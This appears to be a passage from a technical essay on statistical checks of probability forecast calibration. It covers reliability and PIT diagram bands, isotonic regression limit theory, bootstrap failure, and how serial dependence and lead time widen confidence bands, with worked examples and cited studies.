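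Wright's proof also has a gap. Mallick, Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Generalized Asymptotic Limit Theory and Inference for Isotonic Regression*, point out that it implicitly assumes that the errors, divided by their standard deviation, are independent of the regressor, here the forecast. Yes-or-no events can't satisfy this assumption because the possible values of the scaled error depend on the true probability. They are 3 and −1/3 at a probability of 10%, and 1 and −1 at 50%. Mallick and colleagues prove the limit without this assumption, so the formula holds for event forecasts, provided the cases are independent and identically distributed.

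### How the software chooses

For consistency bands, the CORP software chooses a method from the number of cases n and the number of distinct forecast values k:

| Size of the record | Method |
|---|---|
| n up to 1,000 | Resampling |
| n from 1,001 to 5,000, and at most 50k | Resampling |
| Any other record with n at least 8k² | Normal limit |
| Any other record with n below 8k² | Chernoff limit |

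With 1,024 cases, a forecaster who uses ten values gets the normal limit and one who uses twenty gets the Chernoff limit. Someone who forecasts in whole percentages has up to 101 values and would need 81,608 cases for the normal limit, or more than 220 years of daily forecasts.

The software uses resampling for confidence bands at every sample size because the true curve may have flat stretches. Consistency bands don't have this problem because the diagonal has no flat stretches.

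### What dependence does to each limit

Both formulas rely on independence in two ways. Independence justifies the limit theorem, which approximates sums of errors by a normal variable or a Brownian path. It also justifies using the variance p(x)(1 − p(x)) without covariance terms between cases.

When forecasts take only a few distinct values and dependence fades quickly over time, the large-sample distribution is usually still normal, but the long-run variance of the errors at each forecast value, which includes their covariances, has to replace p(x)(1 − p(x)). For Ben, who says 70% every day, this triples the variance, so the correct band is √3 ≈ 1.73 times as wide as the usual one. A longer record narrows both bands but doesn't change that ratio.

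Dependence may matter less when forecasts are continuous. Pinson and colleagues point out that cases with similar forecasts may be scattered over the record. This argument gets stronger as the record grows, because each PAV group then covers a narrower range of forecasts and two consecutive days are less likely to fall in the same group.

To estimate roughly how much this could help, suppose the errors are correlated as Ben's are, at 0.5 from one day to the next, 0.25 over two days and so on, while the forecasts themselves vary independently from day to day. If a group holds a share w of all cases, the variance of its average error is about 1 + 2w times its value under independence. The band widens by the square root of that factor in the normal limit, but only by the cube root in the Chernoff limit.

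| Forecasts | Cases | Share of cases in one group | Variance factor | Band should be wider by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | Any large number | 100% | 3.0 | 1.73 |
| Ten equally common values | Any large number | 10% | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| Any value, evenly spread | 100 | 22% | 1.4 | 1.13 |
| Any value, evenly spread | 1,000 | 10% | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| Any value, evenly spread | 10,000 | 4.6% | 1.09 | 1.03 |

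For the evenly spread forecasts, the correction slowly goes to zero as the record grows. If this argument is right, the usual band is eventually correct for these forecasts even though their errors are dependent.

### Theorems for dependent data

Much of the theory of isotonic regression under dependence is about trends over time. Anevski and Hössjer (*A general asymptotic scheme for inference under order restrictions*) derived limits for estimates of such trends with both weakly and strongly dependent errors. Bagchi, Banerjee and Stoev (*Inference for Monotone Functions Under Short and Long Range Dependence*, 2014) built confidence intervals for the trends and cited the global temperature record from 1850 to 1999 as a motivating example.

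When the covariances between errors have a finite sum, the estimate has the same Chernoff limit as before, except that the long-run variance replaces the ordinary variance. Dependence still affects the limit because points that are close on the horizontal axis are also close in time. With Ben's error correlations, the band would have to be 3^(1/3) ≈ 1.44 times as wide at any sample size.

If correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite, the rate changes too. Fractional Brownian motion, whose steps are correlated over long lags, can then replace Brownian motion in the limit. When correlations fall like the time lag to the power −0.4, the error shrinks only like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data.

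These results don't apply directly to a reliability diagram, because its horizontal axis shows forecasts rather than time. Fokianos, Leucht and Neumann (2017), in *On Integrated L^1 Convergence Rate of an Isotonic Regression Estimator*, study a closer setting, where the regressor can be random and dependent over time. They prove that, with one continuous regressor, the average absolute error away from the edges still shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3). They give only this rate, but constructing a band requires the distribution of the error.

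Their conditions also exclude the hard cases of dependence. Each error must have mean zero given all earlier errors and all forecasts so far, which rules out errors that run in streaks, like Ben's. Whatever the past, the next forecast must also not be much more likely than usual to land in any particular range. A forecaster who often repeats yesterday's number violates this condition.

The best support for the idea that dependence does not affect the limit comes from a different estimator, the maximum score estimator, which fits a rule for predicting the sign of an outcome. Seo and Otsu (2016), in *Local M-estimation with Discontinuous Criterion for Dependent and Limited Observations*, prove a general limit theorem for cube-root estimators when dependence decays exponentially, and apply it to this estimator. Only cases in a thin slice of the data affect its limit. As the slice narrows at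 the rate n^(−1/3), the covariances between cases at different times vanish relative to the variance, so the limit is the same as under independence.

Isotonic regression also averages outcomes over a narrow range of forecast values, so the result probably carries over when forecasts vary enough. However, none of these theorems proves this for a reliability diagram, so the claim remains a heuristic.

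### Persistent and nearly constant forecasts

The heuristic requires that two days close together rarely fall in the same narrow range of forecasts. Suppose instead that a forecaster leaves the forecast unchanged on 80% of days and draws a new one on the rest. If one day falls in a group, the next day then has at least an 80% chance of falling in it too, however narrow the group is. With the same error correlations as before, the variance factor never falls below about 2.3, and the band should be about a third wider than the usual one, however long the record is.

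Dependence in such a record still decays exponentially, so fast decay alone is not enough. Seo and Otsu's calculation also requires two nearby cases to fall in the thin slice together about as rarely as independent cases would. This is a clear concern for recession forecasts, because the economy changes slowly and a forecaster may have little reason to change the forecast much from month to month. If a forecast drifts steadily upward over the whole record, sorting by forecast is the same as sorting by time, and the results on trends apply with their full long-run variance.

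Nearly constant forecasts cause a different problem. If 1,000 forecasts are spread evenly between 68% and 72%, the formula for the Chernoff limit implies groups about 3.2 points wide. One group would then hold about 80% of all cases, leaving the forecaster in practice almost as exposed as Ben. That share would eventually shrink, but bringing it down to 10% would take about 525,000 cases, or over 1,400 years of daily forecasts.

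### Why the bootstrap fails for cube-root estimators

The software computes all its confidence bands by resampling, so it matters whether resampling works for isotonic regression. In *Inconsistency of bootstrap* (2010), Sen, Banerjee and Woodroofe found that the bootstrap fails for the Grenander estimator. Seo and Otsu note more generally that the ordinary bootstrap is typically invalid for cube-root estimators. In their paper on honest calibration bands, Dimitriadis and colleagues cite the bootstrap's inconsistency for isotonic regression as a reason to look for another method.

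The problem is the shape of the fitted curve. Over a distance of n^(−1/3), the smooth true curve is close to a sloping line, but the PAV estimate is a staircase with steps about that wide. More data does not remove this difference, because the steps and the scale that determines the limit shrink at the same rate. Resampled curves therefore scatter around a staircase, and their spread does not converge to the spread of the PAV estimate around the true curve.

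*Bootstrap-Assisted Inference for Generalized Grenander-type Estimators* (2023) attributes the failure solely to this kind of mismatch and proposes a bootstrap that changes only the part that is too rough. An earlier fix, in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* (2017), uses an estimate of the slope at the point of interest, which standard smoothing methods can provide.

An inconsistent bootstrap can still work in practice, and CORP's confidence bands did well in simulations. But no theorem guarantees that they will do well elsewhere, even for independent cases.

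Mallick and colleagues recommend HulC, which needs neither a bootstrap nor an estimate of the slope. It splits the cases into batches, fits the curve to each batch, and takes the range from the lowest to the highest estimate at x. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, five independent estimates all miss on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, so the range contains the true value about 94% of the time. They prove that the limit distribution is symmetric, which makes the method valid in large samples.

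The proof assumes independent cases. With a long weather record, one could use five consecutive stretches as the batches, since the stretches would be nearly independent even if single days are not. That seems promising, but it would need its own proof.

### Honest bands

The honest confidence band of Dimitriadis and colleagues does not rely on limit theorems. It assumes only independence and a true curve that never decreases, so the curve may have flat stretches, kinks or jumps.

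For example, consider the group of cases with forecasts between 60% and 70%. Since the curve never decreases, each case has a true probability at least as high as the one at the group's lowest forecast. If events were rare in the group, the true probability at that lowest forecast can't be high, and neither can the probability at any forecast below it. The same reasoning gives a lower bound for the group's highest forecast and every forecast above it. Both bounds are calculated using exact binomial limits (the Clopper–Pearson method).

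The band is built by repeating this for every run of neighbouring forecast values and keeping the tightest bounds at each point. With N distinct values there are N² + N bounds, so each may fail with probability at most α / (N² + N) to keep the total chance of error below α. For a 95% band with 1,000 distinct values, that limit is about one in 20 million.

This makes the band very cautious. In simulations with 512 to 32,768 cases and a nominal level of 95%, coverage was above 99.8% for all the non-decreasing curves, and 162 of the 192 reported rates were exactly 100%. Even so, for one model of low birth weight, checked on a million US births, the band put the true probability for a 5% forecast between 4.6% and 6.7%. Independence is also a reasonable assumption there, since one mother's delivery has little bearing on another's.

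Adding up the error probabilities does not require independence, because the chance that at least one bound fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Independence is needed only for comparing the number of events in a run with a binomial count, but the band's guarantee depends on that comparison. Ben has only one forecast value, so his 95% band is an ordinary binomial interval, and with his wet spells it would cover the true probability only about 74% of the time.

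The band has more slack when a forecaster uses many values. With 1,000 values, tripling the variance of a count would raise the chance that its bound fails from one in 20 million to about one in 1,000. That chance is still small for a single bound, but there are about a million bounds, so their failure probabilities sum to more than one and no longer guarantee anything about the band. The band might still do well in practice, because its bounds overlap heavily and tend to fail together.

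### Daily solar flare forecasts

In a 2023 paper on diagnostic plots, Dimitriadis and colleagues drew 90% consistency bands and 90% honest bands for one-day-ahead forecasts of solar flares of class C1.0 or stronger. The record has 577 days from 2016 and 2017, and flares occurred on 30.3% of them. They examined four forecasters closely:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration component |
|---|---|---|
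| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.006 |
| SIDC (Royal Observatory of Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| ASSA (Korean Space Weather Agency) | 0.184 | 0.007 |
| MCSTAT (Trinity College Dublin) | 0.193 | 0.034 |

The NOAA and ASSA curves stay mostly inside their consistency bands, and their honest bands contain the diagonal. Dimitriadis and colleagues judge the other two miscalibrated, but they describe the fault as overprediction in one passage and underprediction in another.

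With 577 cases, the honest band is too wide to show that any of these forecasts is close to calibrated. If a forecaster used 100 distinct values, a run of 100 cases with 50 flares would give bounds about 20 percentage points on either side of 50%, compared with about 8 for an ordinary 90% interval. The diagonal lies inside the NOAA band, but this is only weak evidence that the NOAA forecasts are calibrated.

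Independence is also doubtful. Flares come from active regions on the Sun, and a region can stay in view from Earth for about two weeks, so consecutive days often share the same source. A forecaster who watches that region will probably issue similar probabilities for several days in a row, which puts those days in the same group. This is the persistent case, in which continuous forecast values offer little protection against dependence. If the forecasters misjudge how active a region is, they will err in the same direction until it rotates out of view, and both kinds of band will be too narrow because 577 such days contain less evidence than 577 independent ones.

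## How much dependence widens the true band

The correlations between cases determine how much less evidence a dependent record contains. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the terms of an average, such as the errors of n forecasts. Each term has variance σ², and terms that are k steps apart have correlation ρₖ. The variance of their sum is the sum of all n² covariances. Of these, n are the variances of single terms. There are n − k pairs that lie k steps apart, and each pair counts twice, with covariance σ²ρₖ. Dividing by n² gives

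Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ],

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. If the correlations fade within a small part of the record, k/n is close to zero wherever ρₖ matters, and the bracket is close to

D = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …).

The long-run variance is σ²D, where D is the inflation factor due to dependence. The effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give the same uncertainty, is n/D. The correct band is therefore √D times as wide as the usual one, which assumes independence.

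The sum is easy to work out for a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is r times the previous one plus fresh noise. The correlation at lag k is then rᵏ, the correlations add up to r/(1 − r), and

D = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

Ben's errors have r = 0.5, which explains why his variance triples and makes his 100 days worth about 33 independent ones.

| r | Inflation factor D | Effective sample size of 400 cases | Coverage of a nominal 90% band |
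|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.54 | 743 | 98% |
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 327 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 267 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 133 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 71 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 21 | 29% |

Weak correlation does little harm, but the damage grows quickly once r passes about 0.5.

### A worked example with 400 forecasts

Pinson and colleagues simulated records of 400 PIT values from a calibrated forecaster. They specified the dependence on a normal scale, applying the inverse of the standard normal distribution function to each PIT value, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes 1.96. In one design, the transformed values have correlation exp(−0.3k) at lag k.

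An analyst can check the forecast median by computing the share of outcomes that fall below it. This share is an average of 400 indicators, each equal to 1 if the outcome is below the median and 0 otherwise. The formula for D therefore uses the correlations between the indicators, which are weaker than those between the transformed values.

For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, the chance that both are below zero is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Subtracting (1/2)² gives the covariance between the indicators that each variable is below zero, which is arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Each indicator has variance 1/4, so their correlation is (2/π) arcsin(ρ).

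| Lag k | Correlation of transformed PIT values | Correlation of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The indicator correlations sum to about 1.91 over all lags, so D is 1 + 2 × 1.91 ≈ 4.8. The effective sample size is 400/4.8, or about 83.

The usual 90% band for 400 cases, from 0.46 to 0.54, is based on a standard deviation of 0.5/√400 = 0.025. The true standard deviation is 0.025 × √4.8 ≈ 0.055, so the correct band runs from about 0.41 to 0.59. The usual band ends 1.645/√4.8 ≈ 0.75 true standard deviations from the centre. A normal variable stays within that distance about 55% of the time, and the simulated rate was 56%. A calibrated forecaster would fail this check almost half the time, although the analyst expects one failure in ten.

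The formula (1 + r)/(1 − r) gives the wrong answer here with either lag-one correlation. The transformed values' correlation, 0.74, gives 6.7, which is too high because the indicators are less correlated than the transformed values. The indicators' own correlation, 0.53, gives 3.3, which is too low because their correlations fall more slowly than the powers of 0.53 as the lag grows.

The factor also depends on which part of the forecast distribution the analyst checks. At the 5% quantile, the indicators have a lag-one correlation of about 0.40, D is about 3.2, and the usual band has roughly 65% coverage. Extreme outcomes are rarer and come in shorter runs than outcomes on one side of the median, so the usual band errs most in the middle of the diagram.

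### Correlation that narrows the band

In an appendix, Pinson and colleagues set out to prove that "any type of correlation" makes the correct bars wider. They treat the number of outcomes below a forecast quantile as a beta-binomial count. This is the hidden-rate model from the power-cut example, with the rate drawn from a beta distribution whose mean α is the nominal level of the quantile. For N outcomes, the variance of the observed share is

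α(1 − α)/N × [1 + (N − 1)/(σ + 1)].

(The appendix calls σ the variance of the beta distribution, but the formula holds only if σ is the sum of its two shape parameters.) The bracket is always larger than 1, and the appendix concludes that dependence always widens the bars.

That conclusion follows from the model's assumption that every pair of cases has the same correlation ρ, however far apart in time they are. Under this assumption, the general formula for the variance of an average contains the factor 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The beta-binomial model is therefore the special case in which ρ = 1/(σ + 1), which is positive for any σ above zero. Equal correlation is reasonable for houses that share a winter, but not for a time series.

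Because the beta-binomial model gives every pair of cases the same correlation, it is also a poor guide to how the error changes with the length of the record. Matching the inflation factor of 4.8 at 400 cases would require a correlation of about 0.0095. At 4,000 cases, the beta-binomial factor would then be about 39, while the factor for correlations of exp(−0.3k) would still be 4.8.

Negative correlation narrows the true band. Suppose it rains on half of all days, each day has a 65% chance of differing from the day before, and a forecaster always says 50%. The correlation between consecutive days is −0.3, so D is 0.54. Over 100 days, the count of wet days has a standard deviation of about 3.7 instead of 5, and the usual 90% band from 42 to 58 contains the count about 98% of the time. The usual band is therefore too wide, and an analyst who uses it will miss faults that could be detected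 in a record of this length.

Positive correlation is probably much more common in weather and economic records, so the appendix is right about most cases in practice. But its claim needs the condition that the correlations add up to more than zero. The simulations in the same paper could not have shown that this condition was missing, because neither of their two correlation patterns, including the one with a seasonal cycle, ever goes below zero.

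### Dependence in Brier scores

A forecaster's Brier score is also an average over cases, so its uncertainty has an inflation factor too. Wilks (2010), in *Sampling distributions of the Brier score and Brier skill score*, worked out the size of this effect for yes-or-no events. The Brier skill score is the proportion by which a forecaster improves on the Brier score of a reference forecast, usually the long-run event frequency.

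The calculation starts from the exact sampling variance of the Brier score for independent cases, which *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (2008) derived from the moments of the forecasts and outcomes. Jarman and Smith (2018) describe the rest of the design in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*. Wilks simulated serially dependent records from a model with beta-distributed forecasts and an event probability that is a linear function of the forecast. He compared the simulated variance with the exact one as a ratio for each setting, then fitted formulas to these ratios to obtain effective sample sizes. Wilks judged 3,000 cases, or more than eight years of daily forecasts, sufficient for estimating skill with the Brier score.

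Serial dependence made uncorrected confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small. The effect grew as the forecasts became more accurate and as the event became rarer. The skill score was less sensitive to dependence than the Brier score, probably because the forecasts and the reference forecasts cover the same wet and dry spells, whose effects partly cancel in the ratio. Tests based on the skill score were also more powerful, particularly for inaccurate forecasts of rare events.

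Lahiri and Yang (2016), in *Asymptotic variance of Brier (skill) score in the presence of serial correlation*, derived variances for the Brier score and the Brier skill score that allow for weak serial correlation. In a macroeconomic application, they found that the conventional variances understate the uncertainty.

Wilks expects more inflation with better forecasts because accurate forecasts of autocorrelated events come to resemble the events, so they must be autocorrelated themselves. But the more accurate of two forecasters doesn't always have more inflation. In the town with wet spells, Ben's daily score is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so his scores are exactly as correlated as the weather, and their inflation factor is 3. Cleo is more accurate, with an average score of 0.158 against Ben's 0.21, but her inflation factor is only about 1.4.

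Cleo's factor is above 1 even though her errors are uncorrelated. Rain is easier to predict after a wet day than after a dry one. Her expected Brier score is 0.13 after a wet day and 0.23 after a dry day, so her good scores cluster in wet spells. A confidence interval for her average score should therefore be nearly a fifth wider than the usual one.

### Choosing the series to check

The inflation factor is computed from the terms being averaged. For the PIT diagram at the median, these terms indicate whether each outcome fell above or below the forecast median. For a bin of a reliability diagram, they are the errors on days when the forecast falls in the bin and zeros on all other days. The raw outcomes are usually the wrong series to use, because a good forecast may already have used the information that makes them predictable.

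Jarman and Smith show with simulated systems that the autocorrelation of the outcomes can mislead in both directions. They scored each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the outcome.

| System and forecast | Lag-one correlation of outcomes | Lag-one correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive series, forecast from the previous value | 0.9 | about 0 |
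| Autoregressive series, long-run distribution every time | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Lorenz system (a simple chaotic model), better forecasts | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| Lorenz system, worse forecasts | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Logistic map (a chaotic formula), forecast from the rounded previous value | about 0 | 0.52 |

An analyst who took r = 0.9 from the outcomes would conclude that 400 cases are only as informative as 21 independent ones. That figure is far too low for the forecaster who uses the previous value, because that forecaster's 400 scores are independent. For the logistic map, the outcomes look like pure noise, but the scores depend on each other because some states are harder to predict than others and a fixed rule determines each state from the one before.

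The logistic map also shows why the lag-one correlation alone can't establish whether dependence inflates or deflates the variance of the average score. Jarman and Smith describe the variance as inflated in their text but as deflated in a figure caption. The lag-one correlation is 0.52, but negative correlations at later lags could outweigh it.

One recommended check doesn't require choosing lags. The analyst averages the scores over consecutive stretches, shuffles all the scores, averages again over stretches of the same length, and compares how much the averages vary. For 128 scores from the Lorenz system in stretches of 16, the averages had a variance of 0.15 in the original order and 0.05 after shuffling. This threefold difference means that an average of 16 consecutive scores varied about as much as an average of five independent ones. The estimate is rough because each variance comes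 from only eight averages, but the autoregressive formula gives a similar ratio of 2.6 for the record's lag-one correlation of 0.45.

### Correlograms and formal tests

A correlogram plots the autocorrelations of a series against the lag. If the cases are independent, about 95% of the estimates fall within 1.96/√n of zero, or ±0.10 for 400 cases. Analysts often apply the normal transformation to PIT values first so that they can use standard time-series tools.

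Pinson and colleagues drew correlograms for nearly 1,000 hours of wind speeds at Horns Rev, an offshore wind farm in Denmark. They used the same forecast for every hour, the distribution of all those wind speeds, so the PIT diagram is on the diagonal by construction. But the PIT values were positively correlated at lags of up to 24 hours. They also mention that Diebold and colleagues refined the method by looking at correlograms of powers of the centred PIT values. Squared values can show that a forecaster's spread is too small for days at a time, even if the errors have no consistent direction.

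The Ljung–Box test combines the first m estimated autocorrelations r₁, …, rₘ into

Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ²/(n − k),

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom if the series is independent. The choice of m matters. If 400 cases have an autocorrelation of 0.1 at lag one and almost none later, Q is about 4.0. That is above the 5% limit of 3.8 for m = 1, but well below the limit of 9.5 for m = 4.

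The Berkowitz test fits a first-order autoregressive model to the normal-transformed PIT values. It jointly tests whether their mean is zero, their variance is one and their first-order autocorrelation is zero. A rejection can therefore come from miscalibration, dependence or both.

A series that passes such tests may still be too dependent for the usual band. With 92 cases, as at Niamey, a single autocorrelation must exceed about 0.20 to be significant, but in an autoregressive series that much correlation cuts the coverage of a 90% band to 82%. Weak correlation at many lags is even harder to detect. If 400 cases have a correlation of only 0.02 at each of the first 100 lags, the inflation factor is about 4.5, even though each correlation is well within the ±0.10 limits.

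Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, applied the Ljung–Box and Berkowitz tests to quarterly forecasts of US inflation. They combined the forecasts of four models in twelve versions, each discounting past performance at a different rate, and then applied six recalibration methods separately to each version. Before recalibration, all twelve versions failed the Ljung–Box test on lags one to four, the Berkowitz test and three of four tests for uniform PIT values. After recalibration by any of the six methods, all twelve passed the Berkowitz and uniformity tests but still failed the Ljung–Box test. Wu and Griffin suggest that the two tests' results differ because the Berkowitz test checks only first-order dependence.

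As with the Bank of England's forecasts, autocorrelated PIT values weaken the evidence that the original forecasts were miscalibrated. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of uniformity uses the largest distance between the PIT diagram and the diagonal, which was 0.132 for one of the twelve versions. With roughly 150 quarters, the usual 5% limit is about 0.11. In an autoregressive series, a lag-one correlation of only 0.2 would inflate the variance by a factor of 1.5 and raise that limit to about 0.135. The forecasts may well have been too high on average, as the PIT histogram suggests, but the test overstates how certain this is.

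Recalibration can also add dependence. Some of Wu and Griffin's methods keep adjusting the correction in response to recent PIT values, which can create a pattern in the corrected values. In one of their simulations, an average of 7.1 of the twelve versions passed the Ljung–Box test before correction. None passed after continuously updated beta corrections, while fixed corrections left the number almost unchanged. An analyst who draws a PIT band after an adaptive correction should therefore test the corrected values for dependence, even if the original ones passed.

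## Lead time and the limit it sets on dependence

An analyst usually has to estimate from the record how strongly forecast errors depend on each other. But if the forecaster is calibrated given past information, calibration itself limits which errors can be correlated. If the forecaster learns each outcome before issuing the next forecast, the errors are uncorrelated, even if the weather or economy being forecast is highly persistent. If the forecaster predicts L steps ahead, only errors fewer than L steps apart can be correlated, which limits how much wider the correct band can be than one that assumes independence.

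### One-step forecasts

Let eₜ = Yₜ − pₜ be the error of a yes-or-no forecast with a lead time of one step. Calibration given past information means that eₜ has mean zero given everything known at time t − 1. Any earlier error eₛ is part of what was known then, so

E[eₛ eₜ] = E[eₛ × E(eₜ | known at time t − 1)] = E[eₛ × 0] = 0.

A running total of such errors is a martingale, meaning its expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far. The covariances between errors are zero, so the variance of the total is the sum of pₜ(1 − pₜ), the same variance that the usual resampling produces.

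The argument also applies within a bin of a reliability diagram. The forecast alone determines the bin, and the forecaster knows the forecast before the outcome, so dropping the cases outside the bin leaves the remaining errors uncorrelated.

For example, Cleo forecasts an 85% chance of rain after a wet day and 35% after a dry one. The number of wet days in 100 differs from the sum of her forecasts with a standard deviation of about 4.0, the same as if the days were independent. Her errors are not fully independent, because their standard deviation is 0.48 after a dry day and 0.36 after a wet one. But they are uncorrelated, and dependence changes the variance of a sum only through correlations.

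If a continuous forecast distribution is the true conditional distribution, its PIT is uniform whatever the past was. Earlier PIT values therefore give no information about the next one, so the PIT values are independent. Pinson and colleagues call it a fallacy to expect independent PIT values from reliable forecasts, but they make an exception for this case, citing Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998). Bröcker (2021), in *Testing the reliability of forecasting systems*, calls the result classical and notes that it still holds if the forecaster uses information beyond past outcomes.

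### Checks on chosen days

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid used the martingale argument to prove a general theorem about calibration, which *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) restates. The theorem assumes that the outcomes follow the forecaster's own probability model. Under that assumption, the average outcome minus the average forecast tends to zero on any infinite subset of days chosen using only information available before each outcome.

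Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid worked out the size of the fluctuations in 1993. They give each case a weight wₜ, fixed before its outcome, and compute

z = Σ wₜ(Yₜ − pₜ) / √(Σ wₜ² pₜ(1 − pₜ)).

Under some regularity conditions, z is approximately standard normal for a long record. This approximation doesn't require a model of the weather, because the variance is calculated from the forecasts.

Ben, who says 70% every day, fails such a check. Suppose the check gives weight 1 to days after a wet day and 0 to all others. Out of 100 days, about 70 qualify. Ben's forecasts imply 49 wet days among them, but the true average is 59.5. The denominator is √(70 × 0.21) ≈ 3.8, so z averages about 2.7. A reliability diagram would show nothing wrong with Ben's forecasts in the long run, because it doesn't separate these days from the rest.

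### Intervals without identical cases

A test of perfect calibration rejects almost any real forecaster if the record is long enough, but the rejection doesn't show how far off the forecasts are. Lai and colleagues therefore construct confidence intervals, and they do so without the usual assumption that the cases are independent draws from one distribution.

The method suits records with several forecasts at each time, such as daily forecasts for many towns. For each bin and each day, it computes the sample variance of the outcomes among the towns in the bin. The average of these variances over the days, weighted by the number of towns, is v. If Ȳ is the event frequency among all n cases in the bin, the 95% interval is Ȳ ± 1.96√(v/n). If towns in the same bin have different true probabilities, v tends to be too large, which makes the interval wider than necessary.

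Suppose the forecasts for ten towns fall in the same bin on each of 20 days. Nine towns get rain on half of the days, and three do on the other half. The overall frequency is 60%, and the usual interval extends 6.8 percentage points each way. Lai and colleagues' interval extends only 5.7 points, although the towns clearly share their weather.

This interval is narrower because it covers the average true probability of rain in those towns on those 20 days, given what was known the day before. That average already includes the swings between wet and dry days, so they don't count as noise. An interval for the long-run frequency of rain at this forecast value would have to extend about 13 points each way, even if the days were independent. Someone who wants to know how the forecaster will do next year needs the wider interval.

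Lai and colleagues tested their intervals on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 300 forecasts in five bins. The nominal 95% intervals covered their target between 92.8% and 94.9% of the time. But each data set had only two time periods, so the simulation provides little evidence about long dependent records.

With one forecast a day, no bin ever holds two cases from the same day, so v can't be computed. Lai and colleagues suggest replacing the unknown variance with its largest possible value, 1/4. For 100 cases, the interval then extends 9.8 points each way. That is only slightly wider than the usual interval at a frequency of 62%, which extends 9.5 points, but more than twice as wide as the usual interval at 5%, which extends 4.3.

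They also apply their theory to longer lead times, because a forecast issued five days ahead is still known one day ahead. This is correct, but the target is still the probability given the previous day's information. A five-day forecast can be calibrated given what was known when it was issued and still differ from these one-day-ahead probabilities on average over a season. The interval could then exclude the diagonal even if nothing is wrong with the forecasts.

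Comparisons between lead times avoid this difficulty because both forecasts predict the same outcome. Lai and colleagues compared rain forecasts for Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. The one-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.125, and the two-day forecasts were worse by 0.021 ± 0.010. Each further day of lead time, up to a week, added between 0.007 and 0.020 to the score.

### The climatology forecast at Horns Rev

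The climatology forecast that Pinson and colleagues used at Horns Rev is the same for every hour. It is calibrated overall but does not use recent observations. Each PIT value is an increasing function of that hour's wind speed alone, so it is high in windy hours and low in calm ones. Because wind speed persists from hour to hour, the PIT values stay positively correlated for about a day.

The PIT diagram lies on the diagonal only because Pinson and colleagues built the distribution from the same hours they tested it on. A forecaster in practice would use earlier records. The diagram could then fall far from the diagonal, because the test record covers only about six weeks and may contain only a few dozen separate spells of wind.

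Whether the usual band is right for this forecast depends on the hypothesis being tested. Pinson and colleagues ask whether the PIT values are uniform over the whole record. The climatology forecast satisfies that hypothesis, so the band must be wide enough to allow for its correlated PIT values. Bröcker's hypothesis is that the forecasts are calibrated given past information. A climatology forecast for one hour ahead violates it, because anyone who knows the current wind can do better. The usual band is then correct for testing this hypothesis, and the correlation is evidence against the forecast.

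The conclusion changes if the forecaster uses the same distribution to forecast 24 hours ahead. They then can't know the wind in the 23 hours before the outcome, so correlation over those hours doesn't show that they neglected information.

### Why dependence ends at the lead time

Bröcker proved the general result for ensemble forecasts. With a lead time of L steps, the forecaster issues the ensemble for time n at time n − L, knowing all outcomes and ensembles up to then. If the ensemble is calibrated given that information, the outcome is equally likely to take each rank, whatever the earlier outcomes and ensembles were. The rank at time n is therefore independent of all ranks up to time n − L. At a lead time of one step, all the ranks are independent, and the classical test of flatness is valid.

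Forecasts with a lead time of L steps can have correlated errors when they are made fewer than L steps apart, because some of the same surprises affect them. Bröcker illustrates this with an autoregressive series in which each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus new noise. The error of a ten-step forecast is a weighted sum of the ten noise terms that arrive after the forecast is made. The error of the next forecast includes nine of the same terms, so the two errors have a correlation of 0.89. The errors of forecasts made ten steps apart have no noise terms in common.

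This result also limits the inflation factor D. Take n errors with equal variance σ² and split them into L groups, each made of every Lth case. Within a group, the errors are uncorrelated, so the group's total has variance nσ²/L. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so for the total over all groups it is at most

L × √(nσ²/L) = √L × √(nσ²).

The variance is thus at most L times the usual one, so D ≤ L and the effective sample size is at least n/L.

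The next table shows how close Bröcker's series comes to this limit. The forecaster issues the correct distribution at every step, and the analyst checks the share of outcomes below the forecast median.

| Lead time L | Inflation factor D | Coverage of the usual 90% band | Lowest coverage possible at this lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 80% | 76% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 60% | 54% |
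| 10 | 7.2 | 46% | 40% |

A band √L times as wide as the usual one is therefore safe in large samples, if the sum of the errors is approximately normal. For 100 five-day forecasts of 70%, issued daily, it would run from about 53 to 87 events instead of 62 to 78. If the actual correlations are weak, this band is much wider than necessary, which is a reason to estimate them.

L measures lead time in intervals between forecasts, so the same horizon can give very different values of L. A five-day forecast issued every fifth day has L = 1, and a 24-hour forecast issued every hour has L = 24. Monthly forecasts of inflation over the following year have L = 12. If a statistical office publishes the outcome late, L should also include the delay, because the argument requires the forecaster to know the earlier outcomes.

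The limit applies only to forecasters who meet the hypothesis. It can justify a consistency band, but not a confidence band around a curve that may lie off the diagonal, because it doesn't constrain the errors of a miscalibrated forecaster.

### Bröcker's test of rank histograms

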